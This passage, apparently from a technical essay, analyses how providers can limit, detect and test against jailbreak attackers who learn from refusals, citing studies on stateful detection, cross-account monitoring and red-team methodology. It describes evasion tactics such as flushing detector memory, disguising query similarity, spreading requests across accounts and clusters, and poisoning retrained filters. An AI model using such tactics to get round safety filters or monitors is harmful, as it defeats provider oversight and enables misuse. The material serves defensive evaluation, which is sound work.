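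> filter hidden, fresh guesses: 1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%
> filter known, progress kept: about 28%

An attacker who keeps his progress needs 35 attempts on average, and 28% is the chance that he happens to finish within 20. (With the more exact average of 33 attempts from the earlier calculation, it is 33%.)

Extra accounts weaken the limit. With fifty fresh accounts, the attacker who guesses has 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker who keeps his progress needs far fewer accounts, because he can keep improving the same text after an account is closed. He succeeds 69% of the time with two accounts and 88% with three.

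On average, the guesser uses about 50 accounts before he succeeds, while the attacker who keeps his progress uses about 2. If identity checks and payment cards made each account cost $100, the guesser would spend about $5,000 and the other attacker about $220. Strict identity checks are therefore much more useful once refusals no longer show which filter blocked the request.

A provider could also slow an account down instead of closing it. With a one-hour wait after each refusal, 1,000 attempts take about six weeks on one account, while 35 take a day and a half. But someone using fifty accounts in parallel could make the 1,000 attempts in 20 hours.

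### What a limit costs honest users

Filters A, B and C together refuse 2.48% of honest requests. Someone who makes 1,000 honest requests can expect about 25 refusals and has about an 86% chance of reaching the limit of 20 and losing the account. The limit would remove most of the provider's heaviest users.

The number of honest users who reach the limit falls quickly as the false-refusal rate falls. At a rate of 1%, only about 0.3% of people who make 1,000 requests would reach it. But if one in 10,000 of these users is an attacker, the provider would still ban more than thirty honest people for every attacker. At 0.05%, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production traffic, 1,000 requests would produce an average of 0.5 false refusals, and almost nobody would reach 20 by chance.

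But if the filters block 5% of a virologist's requests, she reaches her 20th refusal after about 400 requests, no matter how low the average refusal rate is across all users.

Letting refusals expire makes a limit less strict. If they expire after a month, someone who spreads 1,000 requests over a year has about two refusals on record at any time and is practically never banned. But an attacker with one account can also collect 19 refusals a month without losing the account. At that rate, a guesser has about a 20% chance of success in a year, and an attacker who keeps his progress can make 35 attempts within two months.

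The provider could also protect honest users by using better evidence, such as the share of a user's requests that are refused. This is 2.48% for an honest user and nearly 100% for an attacker who sends only attack attempts. The attacker can lower his share to the average by adding about 40 harmless requests per attempt, which comes to about 40,000 for 1,000 attempts but only 1,400 for 35.

A provider that runs all three filters on every request could count only the requests that all three flag. If the filters' errors are independent, this count would include most fresh attacks and almost no honest requests. However, once an attacker finds a text that gets past filter A, that text no longer triggers all three, so the count stops rising even though the attacker has become more dangerous.

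### Looking for runs of similar requests

Attackers who learn from refusals tend to send many versions of the same input, and honest users mostly don't. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) used this difference to build a defence for image classifiers. As far as they knew, it was the first to use the history of queries to detect an attack while it was being constructed.

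The defence works as follows:

1. It turns each image a user sends into a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar images similar lists.
2. It compares the new list with those from the same user's earlier queries and finds the 50 closest.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, it reports an attack.
4. The provider closes the account, and the attacker has to open another.

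Chen, Carlini and Wagner count how many times the defence detects an attack before the attack succeeds, which is the number of accounts the attacker needs. Two existing attacks triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average. The best attack they could design against their own defence disguised the similarity between queries. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. When the defence compared raw pixels instead of the network's lists, the same attack triggered only 12, so much of the protection comes from measuring similarity well.

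An attacker could avoid detection altogether by waiting for old queries to leave the memory. If the provider keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise trigger 97 detections takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the old ones by submitting irrelevant images. At one commercial image service's prices at the time, these extra images would have raised the cost of a successful attack from about $20 to about $1,500.

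A ban is also part of the refusal signal, because the attacker can tell from its timing which query was too similar to the others. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest delaying bans until the user's total number of queries reaches the next in a fixed series of values, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker gets at most 10% more queries per account, so he needs about 88 accounts instead of 97, but he learns less about how the defence measures similarity.

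They set the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. That rate is high if a single flag closes an account, and they say a lower one may be necessary in practice. The defence also can't detect an attacker who practises on his own copy of the classifier and sends only the finished attack.

### How detection and false alarms are linked

A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, looked for a mathematical limit on how good this trade-off can be. In their model, an attacker takes an image and sends a second version with a random change δ. Their general theorem amounts to:

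> detection rate ≤ P( length of δ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − f) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the false-alarm rate, here the chance that two unrelated honest images count as similar;
- M is the average distance between two honest images;
- K_L and K_U describe the program that turns images into lists of numbers. It multiplies the distance between any two images by at least K_L and at most K_U;
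- δ changes each pixel value by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation β.

The bound falls as β rises, because an attacker who spreads his queries further apart is harder to detect. The bound rises with f, but only slightly at the rates a provider would accept. Going from f = 0.1% to f = 1% raises M/(1 − f) by less than 1%.

The bound is also usually too loose to be useful. If M is 10 and K_U/K_L is 2, the right-hand side is the chance that δ is shorter than about 20. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values and β = 0.01, the length of δ is almost always close to 0.55, so the theorem allows a detection rate of practically 100%. It limits the defender only if β exceeds about 0.36, and on a scale from 0 to 1 that much noise would obscure most images.

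Hooda and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simple defence that rounds every pixel value and looks for exact matches. The printed bound is valid but far too loose, because it uses the probability that every value changes by more than half a unit, when one changed rounded value is enough to prevent a match. With the probability that at least one rounded value changes, the theorem shows that once attackers alter images enough to make such a change nearly certain, this defence can hardly catch attacks more often than it flags honest images.

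The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues measured false alarms for the similarity measures of two published defences, Blacklight and PIHA, mostly on a million images from each of two collections. They measured detection on 100 images with random changes. In every setting, catching more attack queries meant flagging more legitimate ones. Larger changes made this trade-off worse, but they also gave the attacker poorer information about how to improve his image.

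All of this concerns images. The bound doesn't carry over to text, because rewording a request isn't like adding random noise to pixels and there is no standard measure of distance between prompts. The dependence on traffic probably applies to text too. If any two unrelated honest requests have a 0.1% chance of looking similar, a new request has a 63% chance of resembling at least one of 1,000 stored requests. A memory that covers many users must therefore require more than one match before it acts.

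### Memory across accounts

The defence of Chen, Carlini and Wagner keeps a separate history for each account, so a new account starts with a clean record. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which proposes a per-user defence for language models, acknowledges the same weakness. It suggests that providers make disposable accounts harder to obtain, for example with stronger identity or payment checks, and notes that switching between accounts may create patterns a provider can spot. The argument is sensible, but the paper doesn't test how well identity checks work.

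In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool against about thirty targets by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* cites Anthropic's closure of the accounts involved as evidence that account bans can help. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic found the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

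Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this as requests come in. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then places the request in a cluster of similar requests from all users and keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. If several of these score high enough, or if the new request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. About 99% of traffic never reaches this last step and has almost no extra delay.

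They tested it on cyberattacks divided among several accounts and mixed with harmless conversations:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 2.72% | 75% |
| 10 | With memory across accounts | 2.35–3.09% | 81–87% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | With memory across accounts | 1.47% | 66% |

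An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. Memory helped in both cases, but less as the harmless traffic grew. The running example has about 10,000 honest requests for every attack, so the gain could be even smaller there. Refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations is also far more than a large provider would accept. Flags from such a monitor might be better used to investigate groups of accounts than to refuse requests.

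Six red-teamers also attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked, using 1,159 user identities. Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that it caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people refining an attack reused versions of it after switching accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. This is the most direct evidence that memory can slow a learning attacker. The red-teamers also found ways to scatter related requests over several clusters, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. They say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

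### What an update takes from an attacker

A limit restricts how many attempts an attacker can make, while an update makes his past attempts less useful. Suppose the provider replaces A, B and C from time to time with equally strong filters whose errors are independent of the old ones. The table shows the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts:

| Filters | Attacker who guesses afresh | Attacker who keeps his progress |
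|---|---|---|
| Never change | 9.5% | 98% |
| Change after every 20 attempts | 9.5% | 81% |
| Change after every 10 attempts | 9.5% | 49% |

(With the more exact average of 33 attempts, the last column reads 99%, 87% and 66%.)

Updates don't change the guesser's chances of finding a working attack, because he has no progress to lose. They only shorten how long the attack works. If he finds one at a random moment, it lasts 15 days on average with monthly updates and 3.5 days with weekly ones. This hinders him if he wants to keep using the attack or sell it, but not if he needs only one answer.

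How much an update helps depends on how many attempts an attacker can make between updates. A weekly update barely hinders someone who can make 100 attempts in an hour, so updates need to be paired with a limit on attempts. If the attacker who keeps his progress can make only 20 attempts a week, he succeeds within three weeks 88% of the time if the filters stay the same and 63% of the time if they change weekly.

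Replacing the strongest filter sets the attacker back the most. If he already has a text that works, he needs about 5 more attempts after the provider replaces A, 10 after it replaces B and 20 after it replaces C, provided he keeps his progress against the other two.

An update can also open gaps, because a new filter whose errors are independent of the old one's may pass texts that the old one stopped. The attacker can then resend attacks that failed before. Testing each new filter on past attacks before release reduces this risk. So does retraining the old filter on additional attacks instead of training a new one from scratch, but if the filter changes only a little, more of what the attacker has learned still works.

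### Retraining from a few attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a provider can repair a filter after seeing only a few successful attacks. They gave the defender as little as one example of each of six published types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at different harmful goals, and they retrained a guard model on the imitations and harmless prompts.

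Averaged over three language models, one example of each type of attack cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants the defender hadn't seen, such as those using a different code to disguise the words, by a factor of more than 15. Writing more imitations helped much more than using a better model to write them.

Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, but the test probably underestimates the increase in real use, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, whose creators had already removed inappropriate content.

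Peng and colleagues also compared this with text patterns written by a language model. The patterns worked nearly as well on attacks of the same types but much worse on the variants, so they would be a poor choice against an attacker who rewords the attack after each update.

These results assume that the provider can recognise a successful attack after the fact, which is a large assumption because the attack has already got past the filters. If the provider audits a random 2% of the requests it lets through, as in the earlier example, it first sees a new attack after an average of 50 uses, even if the auditor makes no mistakes. The variants were also fixed in advance, so the test measures how well the repair generalises but doesn't include an attacker who studies the repaired filter.

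Real people responded to repairs in Tensor Trust, an online game that ran in 2023 and 2024. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to get into other players' accounts by writing messages to the models guarding them. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed all 563,349 recorded attacks. When the victim of a successful attack returned to the game within a week, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks against that player then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

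This drop is much smaller than the laboratory results, though the defenders were amateurs rewriting instructions, and players who repair their defences may differ from those who don't. Successful attacks also spread between players. Victims could read the attacks against them, and within a week they had used 10% of the successful ones on someone else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but hadn't reached them. Repairing a filter after one attacker succeeds may therefore also stop people who copied the attack.

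### Who leads when both sides adapt

Earlier sections treated the defender as the leader in a Stackelberg game, but the roles reverse if the defender updates faster than attackers adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slower player in effect leads.

Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to tailor their emails to it, so the provider should choose the filter that will do best against those tailored emails. If the provider instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer should choose the email that will do best after the filter has reacted to it.

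Let L(μ, θ) be the defender's loss when attackers behave in way μ and the filter has settings θ, and let R(μ, θ) be the attackers' loss. The theorem says where the defender's average loss ends up:

> defender slower: the lowest value of L(μ*(θ), θ), where μ*(θ) is the attackers' best reply to θ
> defender faster: L(μ₁, θ*(μ₁)), where θ*(μ) is the defender's best reply to μ, and μ₁ is the behaviour that minimises R(μ, θ*(μ))

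Both results require one side to make a very large number of updates for each update by the other. They also assume that attackers are no-regret learners, that small changes in behaviour or settings have small effects on the losses, and that each side has a single best reply. If the defender is the slower side, every local minimum of its loss must also be a global minimum. A faster defender needs a training method that reliably finds the best reply to current attacks.

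A slower defender also needs many updates, because his average excess loss shrinks in proportion to √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of settings and T the number of updates. Halving the excess loss therefore takes 16 times as many updates, which might be tolerable for three thresholds but is hopeless for the billions of settings inside a guard model.

In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, but it is not always better. In the example with routes X and Y, a defender who could see which route attackers were using and move the strong filters there would let through 10% of attempts. If attackers tossed a coin to choose their route each time, the defender would have no pattern to react to, and 35% would get through, the same as when he led with his own random choice.

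When the game isn't zero-sum, following can be better or worse than leading. In the small table used earlier to explain commitment, the player who chose between a and b got 2.5 by committing to a coin toss. If the other player moves first, he picks c, and the player choosing between a and b can then get at most 1.

Zrnic and colleagues also give cases in which both sides prefer the defender to follow. In one, a company predicts an outcome from features that people can exaggerate by up to B units. With B = 3 and the other quantities set to 1, the company's avoidable loss is 0.45 if it leads and 0.25 if it follows. The people who exaggerate also do better when the company follows. They then exaggerate by only 1 unit, because they know the company would retrain its model to give heavily exaggerated features less weight.

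This restraint depends on people caring about future decisions. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer doesn't care what the provider does to the filter afterwards, so the threat of retraining doesn't deter him.

Users can also manipulate a system that adapts quickly to their behavior. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing program to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on. Attackers could try something similar with a filter that retrains automatically, for instance by sending attacks that resemble a common type of honest request until the filter starts refusing the honest requests too.

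A provider can be the leader and the follower at the same time. An individual attacker who makes 35 attempts in an afternoon will finish before the provider can retrain the filters, so the existing filters have to withstand the attack. Jailbreaks that spread among many people over several weeks are slow enough that a provider who retrains daily can react to them.

### Learning where to put the protection

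Some updates only move existing protection from one place to another. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who does this repeatedly, dividing one unit of protection among several targets in each round. This division sets the probability that each target is protected. Up to C attackers see these probabilities and strike the targets where they expect to gain the most. The attackers come in K types, which value the targets differently. Each attacker can strike up to F targets at once, and the number it strikes is its intensity. The number of attackers, their types and their intensity may change from round to round.

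A defender who always chooses the division that would have worked best against past attacks is predictable, and so easy to mislead. Suppose the defender protects whichever of the two routes has had more attacks so far, and chooses X when they are level. Attackers who know this use Y in the first week, X in the second, and keep alternating. They always attack the unprotected route, so 60% of attempts pass. If the defender had protected X every week, only 35% of the same attacks would have passed.

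Chen, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the attack counts before calculating the best division, so that attackers can't predict it. The defender's regret after T rounds, meaning the average amount by which his total payoff falls short of that of the best fixed division, is then at most:

> 4CF√(K(F + 1)T)

The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and they prove that no method can improve on the √T in general. But the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. With one attacker of one type who can strike two targets, and a weekly payoff for the defender between −2 and 2, the limit on total regret after a year of weekly updates is about 100, or 1.9 per week. After 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 0.14 per round.

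This guarantee assumes that the defender learns the type and intensity of every attacker at the end of each round. A second method needs only the total number of attacks on each target and still achieves regret proportional to √T. However, it assumes that the sequence of attackers is fixed before the game begins, which excludes attackers who adjust their numbers or intensity in response to the defender's past moves. Both methods also rely on the defender finding out about successful attacks, but a provider may never learn that a harmful request got through.

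## Testing a pipeline against attackers who learn

A provider that rarely finds out about successful attacks can pay people, or run programs, to attack its pipeline before anyone else does. Many published tests instead replay a stored list of attacks. This is quicker, but the attacks don't change when a filter stops them, so the measured success rate applies only to attackers who don't adapt.

### What stored attacks can show

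In one of the fuller tests of this kind, Xin and colleagues merged five public collections and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful prompts. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a question about how bomb technology has evolved. They disguised the harmful prompts with ten published jailbreak methods, sent them to seven language models, and tested six filters separately on the results.

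The finding that at least one filter catches nearly every method is weaker than it sounds, because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, flagged every honest prompt, so the attacks it caught prove little. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a filter, which let through at most 9% of prompts for any combination of attack and model. But o3 flagged 14% of the honest prompts and took about 260 times as long as Meta's guard model, LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard flagged only 6% of the honest prompts, but it let through 48% of the attacks for one combination.

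These pass rates also differ from attack success rates. OpenAI's moderation filter let through 81% of one attack's prompts to Llama 2. Without any filter, that attack drew a harmful answer only 19% of the time, so many of the exchanges that passed were harmless.

In the other evaluation, Young compared ten guard models, and all of them did worse on the 145 new prompts than on those from public collections. The drop was 57 percentage points for Qwen3Guard-8B but only 6.5 for one of IBM's models. Part of Qwen3Guard's drop could come from the mix of prompts, because the public set apparently included about 500 harmless ones and the new set only ten. But Qwen3Guard must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so most of its drop came from missing more harmful prompts.

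The two studies found very different detection rates for the LlamaGuard family of filters. LlamaGuard caught 96% of the undisguised harmful prompts in Xin and colleagues' test, while three LlamaGuard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts in Young's. The tests used different model versions, settings and prompts, so the cause is unclear, but a designer shouldn't assume that a detection rate measured on one list of prompts will hold on another.

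Stored attacks show whether a pipeline stops people who copy published jailbreaks. A stored attack that gets through is solid evidence of a weakness, since a learning attacker could use the same text. A good result is much weaker evidence that the pipeline is secure, partly because the stored set may include only one version of each attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how the success rate varies across versions. If nine versions of an attack work 1% of the time and a tenth works 50%, the average is about 6%, but an attacker who finds the tenth version will keep using it.

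### When the attacks adapt

Attackers who adapt succeed far more often than tests with stored attacks suggest. When Xin and colleagues adapted one attack to account for the filter, its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences with attacks adapted to each one.

A provider could reply that such tests give attackers more resources and information than a real service would. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a convincing test shouldn't artificially restrict the attacker's computing budget, but real attackers pay for their requests and can lose their accounts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits the number of queries in its tests for these reasons. Testers may also know more about the filters than an outsider could learn.

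The reply is correct about attackers who get few attempts. A test that allows unlimited attempts and full knowledge estimates what an attacker using the best possible strategy could do, which may be far more than a learner could manage in 20 attempts. But a test that uses a stored list errs in the other direction, because it gives the attacker no chance to learn. In Xin and colleagues' test, the adapted attack needed only 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 2.0 for the standard version. Each round can include several prompts, so a strict limit on refusals might have stopped the adapted attack, but a loose one probably wouldn't have.

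A provider should therefore test with the limits its service enforces, and also without limits, to see what happens if attackers get around them. Comparisons between defences also need equal budgets. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same prompts and judges doesn't ensure this, because many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that test settings can change which of two attacks succeeds more often. On one model, the first attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the second's. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five responses per request, which also meant cutting the first attack's separate searches from five to one, the first attack's success rate was 50 points lower than the second's.

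### A test procedure

The following procedure measures a whole campaign, which is a series of attempts by one tester who can use each refusal to improve the next attempt.

1. Fix the pipeline as users will meet it, including the thresholds, the refusal signal and any penalties.
2. Write down what the testers know, how many attempts and accounts each one has, and whether they may practise on other systems.
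3. Run each campaign until it succeeds or uses up its budget, and record every attempt.
4. Plot the share of campaigns that have succeeded against the number of attempts, and count the refusals before each first success.
5. Run honest traffic through the same configuration and count the false refusals.
6. Remove one filter at a time and run new campaigns.
7. Repeat the test after each update.

The first step rules out a test interface that returns every filter's score. Engineers may find one convenient, but testers who see scores can learn faster than real users could, just as attackers gain from knowing which stage refused them. A test without delays or account bans also makes the attack too easy. If the real service can close an account after 20 refusals, testers should lose theirs at the same point and have to open another.

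Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes on one model were just translations of the request back into English.

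Such mistakes are more likely to occur in long campaigns. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, about 63% of campaigns with 100 failed attempts will contain at least one false success. People should therefore check every success an automated judge reports. They should also check a sample of the failures, because a judge can miss harmful answers too.

### Reading the curve

The running example shows why the number of attempts matters. The table gives the chance of success against filters A, B and C for the two attackers described earlier:

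| Attempts | Guesses afresh | Keeps his progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 28% |
| 50 | 5% | 81% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 98% |

With 20 campaigns of 10 attempts each, a provider would expect about 0.2 successes from the guessers and 1.3 from the learners, a difference too small to tell them apart. With 50 attempts per campaign, it would expect 1 success from the guessers and 16 from the learners. A test that stops early can therefore miss the effect of learning almost completely.

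Even an attacker who learns nothing can benefit from repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, which had no extra filters. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, their language-model judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, although some of those answers were incoherent or off topic.

A provider that counts refusals before the first success will think its pipeline weaker than it is if it averages only over successful campaigns. Suppose testers who keep their progress would need 35 attempts on average to succeed, but they stop after 20. Those who succeed within that limit will have needed only about 14 on average. The provider can avoid this mistake by reporting the whole curve, including unsuccessful campaigns up to the point where they stopped.

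*TRACE* (2026) uses a different summary, which divides the average effort per campaign by the share of campaigns that succeed. It then compares the result with the same figure for an undefended model. In the example with a limit of 20 attempts, this gives:

> 18.3 attempts per campaign / 0.283 successes per campaign ≈ 65 attempts per success

This is almost twice the true average of 35, because the formula treats every failed campaign as wasted. The measure suits attackers who lose their progress when they stop, but its estimate is too high for those who keep it.

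### Measuring false refusals in the same configuration

Stricter thresholds can make any pipeline look strong, so results about attacks mean little unless the false-refusal rate comes from exactly the same settings.

The honest requests also have to resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions. The same threshold flagged between 12% and 27% of prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models the detector was reading.

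Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts instead gave better control of false refusals, but it also exposed types of attack that the detectors, including some with high AUROC scores, often missed. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random honest prompt, so it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would refuse far too many honest users. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the share of each type of attack that a detector catches at a fixed, low false-refusal rate. They tested only attacks that didn't adapt, so a provider would still need to test its pipeline with campaigns by attackers who learn.

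Measuring a low false-refusal rate takes many honest requests. If a pipeline refuses none of 500 honest requests, the provider can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-refusal rate is below about 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 honest requests without a refusal.

Real traffic is plentiful, but it includes some attacks, so some refusals are justified. With 100 attacks per million requests and a false-refusal rate of 0.05%, a pipeline that stopped every attack would refuse about 600 requests per million, and 100 of them would be attacks. People can correct for this by reviewing a sample of the refused requests.

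### What each filter adds

Removing one filter at a time shows whether it is worth the honest requests it refuses. In the running example, the answer depends heavily on which attacker the provider uses for the test:

| Filters | Honest requests refused | Average attempts, guesses afresh | Average attempts, keeps his progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.5% | 1,000 | 35 |
| B and C | 2.0% | 200 | 30 |
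| A and C | 1.5% | 100 | 25 |
| A and B | 1.5% | 50 | 15 |

Adding A to B and C makes the attack take five times as long for the guesser, but adds only five attempts for the attacker who keeps his progress. A designer who relied on stored attacks for testing could easily keep a filter that refuses 5,000 honest requests per million and barely slows an attacker who learns.

Testers need to start new campaigns after the provider removes a filter. Replaying their old texts isn't enough, because they wrote those texts to get past the full pipeline and would probably write different ones for a pipeline without that filter.

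Small differences take many campaigns to detect. The number of attempts the learner needs averages 35, with a standard deviation of about 22. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five attempts that A adds, at the usual 5% significance level, a provider would need roughly 300 campaigns with A and 300 without it. Detecting the 20 attempts that C adds would take only about 12 of each. Most providers could run the second test but not the first, so they may have to judge weak filters mainly by their effect on honest users.

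After an update to the pipeline, some testers should start from scratch and others should continue with texts that nearly worked before. Real attackers keep their old texts, and the second group's results show how much of that work the update has made useless. The provider should also repeat the whole test, not just the part covering the attack that prompted the update. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch one type of attack could make it worse at catching others.

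### What a run without successes proves

Suppose a pipeline stops all of 1,000 independent attempts, each of which had the same probability p of success. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of attempts succeed. For other large numbers of attempts, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts.

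A success rate of 0.3% per attempt still allows a determined attacker to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 0.3%, that is 26% for 100 attempts and 95% for 1,000. Since the true rate could still be 0.3% after 1,000 failed attempts, another 1,000 could very probably include a success. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, the provider would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

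The calculation also assumes that attempts don't improve with practice. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula for K attempts may not describe adaptive attacks. Suppose a provider tests A, B and C with 1,000 unrelated attack texts, each with a 0.1% chance of passing. There is a 37% chance that none gets through. If none does, the provider would estimate that an attacker has at most a 26% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, but an attacker who keeps his progress between attempts has a 98% chance.

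The same problem affects large red-teaming programmes. The 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' pipeline probably included many revisions of earlier texts, so they can't count as 198,000 independent trials.

Counting campaigns instead of attempts removes much of the difficulty, because the attempts within a campaign no longer need to be independent. If 20 independent campaigns of 100 attempts all fail, the provider can say with 95% confidence that such a campaign succeeds less than about 14% of the time. Lowering this limit to 5% requires 59 campaigns that all fail, or 5,900 attempts.

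The campaigns have to be independent, which they aren't if testers share their discoveries. If real attackers are likely to cooperate, the provider should treat a whole team as one campaign. The limit also applies only to attackers with the same budget as the testers and no more skill. It can't be extended to longer campaigns, since an attacker who keeps his progress has a 6% chance of success within 10 attempts and an 81% chance within 50.

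### Expert time and attack cost

Some testers measure effort in hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with AI companies to test their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get answers about biological misuse. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

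These figures measure how long skilled specialists needed to find one universal jailbreak. They don't measure the probability of success or the number of attempts or accounts. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, though a novice could copy an expert's attack if it became public. It also notes that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

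A single search also gives a poor estimate of the average time to success. If times varied like waits for a random event, a result of 7 hours would be compatible with an average from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between the two systems is still probably real. Under the same assumption, if both were equally hard to attack, a gap this large in the second system's favour would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

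AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The time needed varied widely between recent systems and between kinds of request on the same system, so the comparison doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times as strong. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

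The time experts took to break a pipeline can still be useful evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. A safety case that relies on this evidence would need to explain why the likely attackers have less time or skill than the experts did.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures effort in money, estimating what an attacker would expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak. The attacker goes through a fixed pool of possible jailbreaks one at a time and tries each on a few requests before paying for a full test. The estimate depends on the price of a query and on how many jailbreaks in the pool work.

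*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reports results for four models. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

This attacker saves money by dropping jailbreaks that do badly, but he doesn't write new ones in response to refusals. An attacker who did might spend less than the estimate, or succeed where the whole pool failed. The price of a query also leaves out the cost of lost accounts, which can be much larger. At one cent per query, the guesser's 1,000 attempts against A, B and C would cost $10, while the accounts in the earlier example cost $5,000.
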